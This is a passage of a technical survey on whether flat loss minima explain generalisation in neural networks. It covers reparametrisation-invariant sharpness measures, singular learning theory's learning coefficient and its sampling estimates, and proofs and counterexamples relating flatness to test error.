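where P is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities minus ppᵀ. Researchers often replace it with a simpler upper bound:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The exact measure also stays the same, but ‖W‖² can grow without limit. For example, with two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weights 0 and log 2, the probabilities are ⅓ and ⅔, the exact measure is 0.107 and the proxy is 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights raises the proxy to 95.3.

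Subtracting the average row from W before computing the norm fixes this, because it gives the smallest value of the proxy among all shifted versions. In the example, that value is 0.107, equal to the exact measure. Less extreme shifts also inflate the proxy. Opazo shows that the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles it on average, compared with the centred weights.

The flaw matters most when the proxy is used as a training penalty, as in an experiment on whether flatness drives grokking. Two copies of the same classifier with different shifts receive different updates, so the penalty acts on something other than a property of the function. In 45 one-step tests on arithmetic and image models, large shifts made the copies diverge under the raw proxy but not under the repaired penalty. With three or more classes, changing the penalty's strength cannot in general correct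 the difference.

The same proxy appears in a guarantee against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) derives this guarantee of local robustness from relative flatness. Opazo finds a separate error in the guarantee, which leaves out the gradients of the individual examples. These gradients add up to zero at a minimum of the average loss, but each one need not be zero. In a counterexample with three training examples, the loss rises by over 210 times as much as the guarantee allows.

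### Whether a repaired measure is still flatness

If a measure stays the same under every change to the weights that preserves the function, then it assigns one value to each function, and one could in principle compute it without knowing the weights. Curvature may be a convenient way to calculate that value, but the value is a property of the function, as Bennett's weakness is. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) similarly treats sharpness as dependent on the function a network has learned.

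Most of the repaired measures fall short of this, as the rows with split, idle and cancelling neurons show. They depend on how a particular network builds a function as well as on the function itself. Even the lowest value that rescaling can reach depends on the architecture. In a chain of m weights with product 1, the flattest minimum has a largest eigenvalue of 2m, so the lowest value for y = x is 4 with two weights and 20 with ten. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* reports this roughly linear growth with depth.

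Measuring the function instead of the curvature still leaves a choice of scale. One natural measure is the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which Miyagawa's chain controls. Dinh and colleagues point out that this gradient depends on the coordinates of the data. If a programmer divides every pixel value by 255 and adjusts the first layer to compensate, the predictions stay the same but the gradient becomes 255 times as large.

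## The view that degeneracy matters more than curvature

The repaired measures of sharpness keep second derivatives and correct them for scale, whereas singular learning theory drops them. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s, according to *Conference on singular learning theory*, a report from MPI-CBG, a Max Planck institute that hosted a workshop on the theory in October 2026. The theory concerns singular minima, which are typical of overparametrised networks. According to the theory, the Hessian is the wrong tool for these minima, and what matters is how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss shrinks.

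At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the settings with excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to

ε^(d/2) / √(det H)

where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume. The true volume close to the minimum is finite, but the Hessian can't show how it depends on ε, because higher-order terms decide that.

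### The learning coefficient

Take a small ball around a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its power series near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and the logarithm appears only if m is at least 2. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

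The loss in this definition is the average over the data distribution, not the training loss. If we used the training loss, λ would be half the number of training examples at a typical exact fit to generic data, whatever the labels.

Simple substitutions give λ for the small losses from earlier sections:

- For x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- For x² + y⁴, write x = ε^(1/2)u and y = ε^(1/4)v. The region becomes u² + v⁴ < 1, whose area is about 3.50, so the original area is 3.50 · ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4.
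- For x⁴ + y⁴, both coordinates shrink by ε^(1/4). The area is 3.71 · ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For (ab − 1)², the region is a strip along the hyperbola. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly changes, so λ = 1/2.
- For (xy)², the region is a cross around the two axes that bulges where they meet. In a square of side 1 centred on the crossing, its area is 4√ε · (1 + log(1/(4√ε))), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

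The table gives the low-loss area inside a square of side 1 centred on the minimum, which is (1, 1) for the hyperbola and the origin for the others.

| Loss | Minima in the square | λ | m | Area for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area for ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | One point | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| x² + y⁴ | One point | 3/4 | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | One point | 1/2 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.00037 |
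| (ab − 1)² | A curve | 1/2 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| (xy)² | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.0035 |

The isolated minimum of x⁴ + y⁴ has more than twice as much low-loss area around it as the whole stretch of hyperbola, and both areas shrink at the same rate as the loss threshold falls. For x⁶ + y⁶, λ is 1/3, so an isolated point can be more degenerate than a curve. By the definition of Mehta and colleagues, every point of the hyperbola is flat and the minimum of x⁴ + y⁴ is not. Knowing whether each of two minima is isolated is therefore not enough to tell which is flatter by volume.

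*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists rules that shorten such calculations. If a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, λ is the sum of their coefficients. Here x² contributes 1/2 and y⁴ contributes 1/4. If the loss is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. A suitable change of coordinates puts any analytic loss into product form, though finding one is often hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial in two variables.

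If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it, λ is half the number of perpendicular directions. Luo and colleagues studied a network with two exponential neurons where this condition doesn't hold at every minimum. Its six weights can reproduce the target function on two planes and on a line that meets them. At a typical point of a plane, the loss rises quadratically in four directions, so λ = 4/2 = 2. At a typical point of the line, it rises quadratically in three directions and with the fourth power in two more, so λ = 3/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2. The low-loss volume therefore shrinks at the same rate around typical points of the line and the planes, although the Hessian has more zero eigenvalues on the line. Where the line meets a plane, λ is again 2, but the volume has an extra logarithmic factor.

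Not every kind of singularity lowers λ. The set of functions that a network with polynomial units can compute may itself have singular points, where one might expect λ to drop. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that λ does not drop at one class of these points. There, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the network's symmetries.

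Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the exponent λ. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the low-loss strip is about 0.014 wide at (1, 1) and 0.002 wide at (10, 0.1), but λ is 1/2 at both. This answers Dinh and colleagues' objection. However, λ doesn't depend on how steep the steep directions are, so all ordinary minima in d weights have λ = d/2, however sharp they are.

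### What the theory predicts for Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning does not pick one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, gives more weight to settings that fit the training examples, and averages the predictions of the resulting posterior distribution. Its success depends on the free energy

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density and Lₙ is the training loss on n examples, measured as a negative log-likelihood such as cross-entropy. A low free energy means that the model and its prior together predicted the training data well. Watanabe's formula is

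Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

where w₀ is an optimal setting of the weights and λ is the smallest coefficient among all such settings. For an ordinary minimum, λ log n is (d/2) log n, the classical penalty for having d weights.

The penalty arises because n examples are too few to reliably tell apart parameter settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n. These settings take up a share of the prior volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ log n, up to a constant.

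The formula also predicts test loss. The expected test loss after n examples equals the expected rise in free energy when one more example arrives. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the Bayesian prediction has an expected test loss of

L(w₀) + λ/n

plus smaller terms. So λ measures how quickly Bayesian learning approaches the best loss that the model can reach.

These results assume that the examples are independent, the weights lie in a bounded set, the loss is analytic, and all optimal settings of the weights make the same predictions. Watanabe also requires "relatively finite variance", which means that the log-ratio between the optimal model's probability for an example and another model's has a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean. This holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the data source exactly. It may fail for a singular model that can only approximate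 the source, and the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

The formula also applies to separate regions of weights, each with its own loss L and coefficient λ. The posterior favours the region with the smaller value of nL + λ log n, so a region with higher loss but smaller λ can be favoured when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. A solution that represents five of the inputs as a regular pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while one that represents all six as a hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. If these losses are negative log-likelihoods and we ignore the bounded terms, the posterior favours the pentagon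 below about 445 examples and the hexagon above that.

If two regions have equal loss, the posterior puts more weight on the one with the smaller λ. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle internal model selection. It is a Bayesian counterpart of the claim that training tends to find flat minima, with degeneracy in place of low curvature.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of λ are known for few networks, deep linear ones among them. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for a ball around the weights w* that training reached. They draw random weights w with probability density proportional to

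exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

Apart from the factor nβ, this is the weighting used in local entropy, and the second term again keeps the samples near w*. The inverse temperature β is 1/log n, a choice that comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

To see why this works, suppose that the volume of weight settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, ignoring the second term. If we average the excess loss over all settings, weighting each by exp(−nβ · excess loss), we get exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. Like the average-loss measure of flatness, the estimate measures how much the loss rises under noise, but here the noise depends on the loss, so it spreads out along flat directions and stays narrow in steep ones.

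The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down a gradient computed on a random batch, pulls them towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. One estimate takes roughly as much compute as running SGD for the same number of steps.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi has derived the true coefficient. The estimates were close to the true values for networks with up to 100 million weights. For a ReLU network with 1,863,690 weights, trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, they estimated a coefficient of about 1,000. If the asymptotic formula applied here, the excess test loss λ/n would be about 0.017, while d/(2n) would be 15.5. Entropy-SGD, which looks for regions of high local entropy, gave lower estimates than SGD in 80 repeated runs.

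### Experiments on larger networks

Lau and colleagues also trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) from 0 to 0.9, with five runs per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish these networks.

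The largest recent test concerns compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a singular model, a code that encodes the weights to a suitable precision and then the data is about λ log n longer than the ideal code length. This extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument to minima where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. It suggests that networks with a lower λ should tolerate coarser rounding of their weights.

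Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of values at that point increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98, although the fits excluded some checkpoints.

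Both quantities rise during training, so any other quantity that grows steadily would also track compressibility to some extent. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. With weight matrices replaced by products of smaller ones, the relation flattened for the largest model late in training. Removing attention heads changed the loss too erratically for a comparison.

Researchers also use the estimate to follow how networks develop. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives what it calls preliminary evidence linking changes in the estimate to stages in which small transformers acquire new structure. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have since used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

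### How far the estimates depend on the sampler

The theoretical coefficient does not depend on the scale of the weights, but the estimate can. Suppose that the loss near w* is exactly quadratic and the sampler works perfectly. A direction with curvature h then adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. Directions much steeper than γ/(nβ) count as a half, and much flatter ones count as almost nothing. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 and nβ to 30, so the cut-off is a curvature of 10. With these settings, the two-weight model would get an estimate of about 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is 0.5 at both. Curvature has come back in through the settings.

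Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But they had adjusted the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling. They say that for real networks the sampler would have to learn this adjustment.

Later experiments had similar problems. For a small network that had grokked, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimates the coefficient at 157 ± 57 for the whole model, using sampler settings from another network, and at 147 ± 2 for one of its blocks. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, although the true coefficient cannot be. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size had to change by a factor of 300 across five experiments to keep the sampler stable.

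Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that the theory of SGLD has gaps for neural networks, that the true coefficients of large transformers are unknown, and that the theoretically justified temperature did not give them stable estimates. They reply that compressibility is an independent check on the estimates. They also cite a proof in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that the temperature acts like the resolution of a microscope. On this reading, an estimate describes the degeneracy visible at one scale, and comparisons are fair only between networks measured with the same settings.

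### Whether the theory applies to ordinary training

Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian average over many weight settings, whereas SGD returns a single setting. This difference matters most in singular models. For the single best-fitting setting, Watanabe shows that the excess test loss is 1/(2n) times the largest value of a squared random function over all the optimal settings. This maximum can be larger when the set of optimal settings is larger. Degeneracy can therefore raise the test loss of a single fitted network, even though it lowers the test loss of the Bayesian average.

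Several results partly close the gap between the theory and gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that Langevin dynamics with a small learning rate is pulled towards more singular parts of the set of minima, and that the pull grows without limit close to them. The proof covers stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each update, but ordinary SGD does not add this noise. Networks with non-analytic units such as ReLU would also need a separate theory. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) argues that the noise in SGD also favours wide regions with many low-loss weights. Levine adds that SGD can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, but still calls it an open question whether gradient descent selects the same solutions as the theory.

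In the two-weight model, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the hyperbola, so the theory's leading terms are the same at every point on it. But random noise pushes the weights towards (1, 1), where the low-loss strip is widest. The width enters the volume law only through the constant c, so a theory that keeps only λ cannot explain this drift, which depends on curvature.

There is also little direct evidence on test error. The ResNet18 experiment covers one architecture and one data set, and it includes no curvature measure for the same networks, so it doesn't show that degeneracy predicts accuracy better than sharpness does. The Pythia experiment measures compressibility, not test error. In most of those models the coefficient rose smoothly during training, so a lower coefficient doesn't by itself mean a better model. Under the theory, a lower coefficient is better only between solutions with the same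 loss. Lau and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the link to generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning.

Even for Bayesian learning, a preference for a low λ need not be a preference for simple functions. Lau and colleagues take up this criticism, which Joar Skalse made in 2023, with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model computes f₁, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes f₂, the loss rises with the sixteenth power, so λ is 1/16. The model therefore favours the lookup table. Lau and colleagues accept that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to express, not how simple the function is in itself. They suspect the two may agree for neural networks, whose weights seem to work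 more like a program's source code than tuning constants, but they have no proof.

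## What has been proved about flatness and test error

Singular learning theory predicts the test loss of a Bayesian average, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. Most proofs linking flatness to the test error of a single network start from the learning rate, which limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at. The remaining step is to determine what a network of limited sharpness can compute, and the answer depends on the setting.

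### The learning rate limits the curvature

As in the two-weight model, a step of gradient descent near a minimum multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ, so the weights move away if λ is above 2/η. A minimum is linearly stable if gradient descent under this approximation, started within a small distance of the minimum, stays within that distance in the long run. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a minimum is linearly stable exactly when the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

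For the loss (ab − 1)², the largest eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), so the stable minima are those with

a² + b² ≤ 1/η

With η = 0.2, the limit on a² + b² is 5, so the stable minima on the positive branch of the hyperbola have a between about 0.46 and 2.19. The smallest value of a² + b² on the hyperbola is 2, so no minimum is stable when η is above 0.5. With η = 0.6, a run started at (1.1, 1.1) ends up alternating between about (0.73, 0.73) and (1.14, 1.14).

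For SGD the batch size matters too. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, study exact fits and call one stable to order k if the k-th moments of the displacement don't grow under linearised SGD. With batch size B, they prove that for every weight wⱼ

average of (∂f/∂wⱼ)²ᵏ over the training examples ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ

For k = 1 the limit is 2/η for any batch size B. For k = 2 it is 4B/η², so smaller batches rule out solutions where a few examples have very large gradients.

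### Flat in the weights, smooth in the inputs

These limits concern changes to the weights, but test error depends on how the output varies with the input. Ma and Ying connect the two through the first layer, where the network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. The gradient with respect to W₁ then has size ‖g‖ · ‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, which has size at most |W₁| · ‖g‖, where |W₁| is the spectral norm. Eliminating g gives

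‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (|W₁| / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

If the loss is half the mean squared error and the network fits the training data exactly, the trace of the Hessian is the average of ‖∇_W f‖² over the training examples. A small trace therefore limits how sensitive the output is to changes in the training inputs, provided W₁ is not too large and no input is too small. Miyagawa's bound for quotient flatness uses the same step.

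In the two-weight model with x = 1, the squared input gradient is 1 at every minimum, and the bound on it is a²(a² + b²). The bound is 2 at (1, 1), 10,001 at (10, 0.1) and 1.0001 at (0.1, 10). It is far too large at the second minimum and nearly exact at the third, although the two are equally sharp. Ma and Ying reply that training keeps neighbouring layers in balance. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps and then hardly changed.

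To get from the training inputs to test error, they add conditions on the data and the network. Suppose that a new input lies within δ of some training input with probability at least 1 − ε, that the network and the target function never exceed M in size, and that the target varies smoothly. The network must also not become much more sensitive to its weights close to the solution. Since x enters only through W₁x, a small change to the input has the same effect as a small change to W₁, so the network is smooth around the training inputs as well as at them. The network and the target agree at the nearest training input and neither changes much on the way to the new one. The test error is then at most of the order of

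n^(1/k) δ² + εM²

This bound needs a large k in high dimensions. If the inputs fill a D-dimensional surface, the nearest of n training inputs is typically at a distance of order n^(−1/D), so the first term shrinks as n grows only if k is greater than D/2. With k = 1, which is flatness alone, the term shrinks only if the inputs lie on a curve.

### Flat solutions recover low-rank matrices

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, prove a much stronger result for a simpler model. The task is to find an unknown d₁ × d₂ matrix M of rank r from m measurements, each a sum of M's entries weighted by known random numbers. The model is a product LRᵀ, where L and R may have any number of columns from r upwards, and the loss is the sum of squared errors on the measurements. An exact fit counts as flat if, among all exact fits, it minimises the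 "scaled trace" of the Hessian, which is the trace with the part for L divided by d₁ and the part for R divided by d₂.

If the measurements are Gaussian and m is at least a constant times r(d₁ + d₂), then with probability very close to 1, every flat solution satisfies LRᵀ = M exactly. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, r(d₁ + d₂) is 400, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. The guarantee holds for any number of columns in L and R.

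The proof turns flatness into a norm. If we could observe M directly, the scaled trace at an exact fit would be

2(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²)

where the double bars again stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The smallest value of this over all factorisations of a given matrix is four times its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With indirect measurements, the formula acquires two rescaling matrices that depend on the measurements, but for Gaussian measurements both are close to the identity. The flattest exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest, slightly rescaled, nuclear norm. Earlier work had shown that minimising the nuclear norm recovers low-rank matrices, and Ding and colleagues show that the argument survives the rescaling.

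Their theorem extends to a network with squared activations and output weights fixed at 1 or −1, because (u·x)² = xᵀ(uuᵀ)x is a linear measurement of the matrix uuᵀ. For matrix completion, where each measurement reveals one entry, they prove only approximate recovery, and it requires more entries than nuclear-norm minimisation, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact. The flat solutions in these theorems also have nearly the smallest possible weights, so the results do not show whether flatness helps beyond a preference for small weights.

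### ReLU networks with one input

Qiao and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and any number of neurons, trained on labels that may be noisy and that the network need not fit exactly. They call a weight setting a stable solution if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, whether or not it is a minimum.

Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Its complexity is the sum of the changes in slope at the kinks, with each change weighted by a factor g that depends on where the kink lies among the training inputs. With the loss L equal to half the mean squared error and the inputs between −1 and 1, Qiao and colleagues prove that

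weighted sum of slope changes ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + √(2L)

At zero loss, the limit is 9.5 for η = 0.1 and 1.5 for η = 0.5. The number of neurons does not appear.

The proof splits the Hessian into a part built from the gradients of the outputs and a part proportional to the errors. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient part is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum of slope changes, and the error part can lower this by at most 2√(2L). Functions with limited slope changes form a small enough class for classical arguments to bound the generalisation gap, which is at most of order n^(−2/5) in the interior of the data range, ignoring logarithms.

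If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared distance from the true function in the interior is of order n^(−4/5). This is close to the best rate any method can achieve, whereas kernel methods cannot do better than n^(−2/3). The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches such a solution, although it did in the paper's experiments. A large learning rate η can also rule out functions as wiggly as the true one, so raising it eventually makes the fit worse.

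Memorising noise requires a sharp solution. Suppose the labels are pure noise and the n inputs are evenly spaced, about 1/n apart. An exact fit then has slopes of order n, which change at the majority of the inputs. These changes add up to order n², and Qiao and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian must then also be at least of order n². Gradient descent can therefore settle at such a fit only if the step size η is at most of order 1/n².

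The guarantee disappears near the ends of the data range, because a neuron that switches on just before the last few inputs affects the loss on only those examples and so adds little to the curvature. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a kink at 0.9 counts about 1/800 as much as the same kink at 0.

### Many inputs, and neurons that respond to few examples

With one input, the edge of the data is two short intervals, but its share of the volume grows with the number of inputs. In a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share of the volume within 0.1 of the surface is 10% for d = 1, 65% for d = 10 and over 99.99% for d = 100. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to inputs spread uniformly over this ball. A neuron that switches on at distance t from the centre has a weighting factor of about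 (1 − t)^(d+2). For t = 0.9, that is 0.001 with one input and 10⁻¹² with ten.

They prove that the generalisation gap of stable solutions goes to zero as the training set size n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also prove that no guarantee for all stable solutions can shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples for d = 10 and about 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 100. For networks trained with weight decay, which favours small weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. At that rate, halving it takes 16 times as many examples in any dimension. Once d is above 7, the guarantee for small-weight solutions therefore shrinks faster than any guarantee for all stable (flat) solutions can.

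The lower bound comes from a family of functions that are hard to tell apart. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many caps that don't overlap. Liang and colleagues give each cap one ReLU neuron that is active only there and as tall as the limit on the function's size allows. Each neuron adds almost nothing to the curvature, so a flat network can include any selection of them. With few training examples in each cap, a learner can't tell which selection is the true one.

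Training produced similar neurons in their experiments. They fitted a network with 2,048 hidden neurons to 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a learning rate of η = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue hovered around 2/η and each neuron responded to at most 10% of the examples, which they call neural shattering. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Because the two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

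Even with one input, including the edges of the data range weakens the best possible guarantee. No method can guarantee an error below the order of n^(−1/2) for this class of functions over the whole range, compared with n^(−4/5) in the interior.

### Flattest networks that memorise

The theorems for ReLU networks cover every solution below a curvature limit. Wen and colleagues consider only the solutions with the smallest Hessian trace among those that fit the training data exactly. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They use mean squared error as the loss.

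For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases (constant terms), all the flattest solutions generalise once the number of training examples, n, is somewhat more than d (of order d log d). Their test error is then at most of order d/n, ignoring logarithms. As with matrices, the proof shows that flatness bounds a norm. If the trace is minimal, the sum over hidden neurons of the size of the input weights times the size of the output weight is below a limit that does not depend on d. Networks with a small sum cannot fit arbitrary labels on that many examples.

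Adding a bias to each hidden neuron reverses the conclusion. Every input is a corner of a cube, so a plane can separate it from all the other inputs, and a neuron with a bias can be active for that input only. Wen and colleagues give each training example its own neuron of this kind. The network fits all the training labels and outputs 0 for every other input. With 30 input dimensions and 100 training examples, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

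To see why this network is as flat as possible, write x′ for the input x with an extra entry of 1 for the bias. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights has two parts. The input weights contribute ‖x′‖² times the sum of the squared output weights of the active neurons, and the output weights contribute the sum of the squared activations. Since p² + q² ≥ 2pq, their total is at least

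2‖x′‖ · |y|

for any network that outputs the right label y. The memorising network reaches this minimum at every training example after a suitable rescaling of its neurons. So does a network with four neurons that computes the product of the first two entries correctly for every input. With d = 30, both have a trace of 4√31 ≈ 22.3, so the trace cannot separate a perfect solution from a useless one.

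Wen and colleagues then trained networks using SAM with a batch size of one, which should in theory reduce the trace. All runs used d = 30 and n = 100.

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM training generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for training sets of a special form | Yes |
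| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In networks with biases, SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data. Layer normalisation divides each example's hidden activations by their norm. Networks with layer normalisation also have memorising solutions of minimal trace, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Low sharpness alone cannot explain why SAM found that solution, and Wen and colleagues do not know what does.

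### Multi-index data

The product of two input entries is an example of a multi-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study such models with Gaussian inputs and as many examples as input dimensions. Their networks have one hidden layer, no biases, and activations such as ReLU or the square function.

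They first remove the effect of rescaling. Take a ReLU neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weight a. Multiplying its input weights by α and dividing a by α changes its part of the trace to roughly

d · a²/α² + α²

apart from constants. The best choice of α gives 2√d · |a|. The flattest rescaled version of a network therefore has a trace of about √d times the sum of the sizes of its output weights.

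From this they derive that a ReLU network whose hidden neurons point away from the true directions needs output weights so large that, even after the best rescaling, its trace is about √n times the minimum. They also conclude that all the flattest exact fits generalise if the target is almost exactly a small network of the same kind and the label noise shrinks faster than 1/n.

The second conclusion can't hold for all ReLU networks. With as many Gaussian training inputs as dimensions, the inputs are linearly independent, so for each one we can choose a neuron that is active on it and inactive on all the others. As in Wen and colleagues' construction, one such neuron per example gives an exact fit with the smallest possible trace. But many of these neurons are active on a new input. If the target is a single ReLU unit, their contributions are all positive and add up to a prediction that grows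 with d, while the target's output does not.

The formula with √d assumes that each neuron responds to about half the training examples. That is true if the hidden weights don't depend on the data, but training adapts them to it. In their experiments, Vardhan and colleagues used random hidden weights and fitted only the output weights. With data from a single direction, the flattest solutions generalised for every kind of unit they tried except ReLU.

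They argue that Wen and colleagues' counterexample depends on discrete data, because d Gaussian inputs would not all be corners of the region they span. But d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions are in general position, so they form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and each input is a corner. The memorising network with biases therefore also exists for Gaussian data.

### A flat minimum of a convex loss

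Flat solutions can generalise poorly even without a neural network. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) study convex losses, which have no separate valleys. They count a minimum as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it.

Each example in their construction is a random string z of 2ⁿ zeros and ones. The model has one weight wᵢ for each position and one extra weight v, and the loss on an example is

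½ · max( √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − ρ, 0 )²

With n training examples, the chance that at least one position is 0 in all of them is about 63%. When this happens, the training loss does not depend on the weight for that position. Setting this weight to 1 and all others to 0 therefore gives zero training loss, and the loss stays at zero everywhere within distance ρ. But half of all new examples have a 1 in that position, so the expected loss on new data is ¼(1 − ρ)², or about 0.20 for ρ = 0.1.

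By contrast, setting v = ρ and all other weights to 0 gives zero loss on every possible example. This minimum is sharp in the sense that raising v by t raises the loss to ½t². The origin also has zero loss on every example, and it is flat. The result therefore shows only that a flat minimum can be bad. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a problem exists in which every flat solution fails.

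They also analyse a training method that takes each gradient at the worst point within distance r of the current weights. They prove that it converges to a flat minimum when r is close to ρ. Yet for a related loss, after T steps its expected loss on new data can be of order

η²(r − ρ)²T

when r is somewhat larger than ρ. They repeat the construction in T separate blocks of weights, so that each step moves a distance of η(r − ρ) towards a bad minimum in a new block. SAM, which replaces the search for the worst point with a single step along the gradient, can end at a sharp minimum and can also do badly on new data. On smooth convex problems with an exact fit, ordinary gradient descent and SGD achieve an expected loss of order 1/n.

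These are worst cases. The construction needs more than 2ⁿ weights, which is over a billion for 30 examples, and it depends on particular step sizes and on how the method chooses between equally bad points. It rules out a theorem that guarantees good test loss from flatness for all smooth convex problems, but it isn't evidence that such failures are common.

### What separates the positive settings from the negative ones

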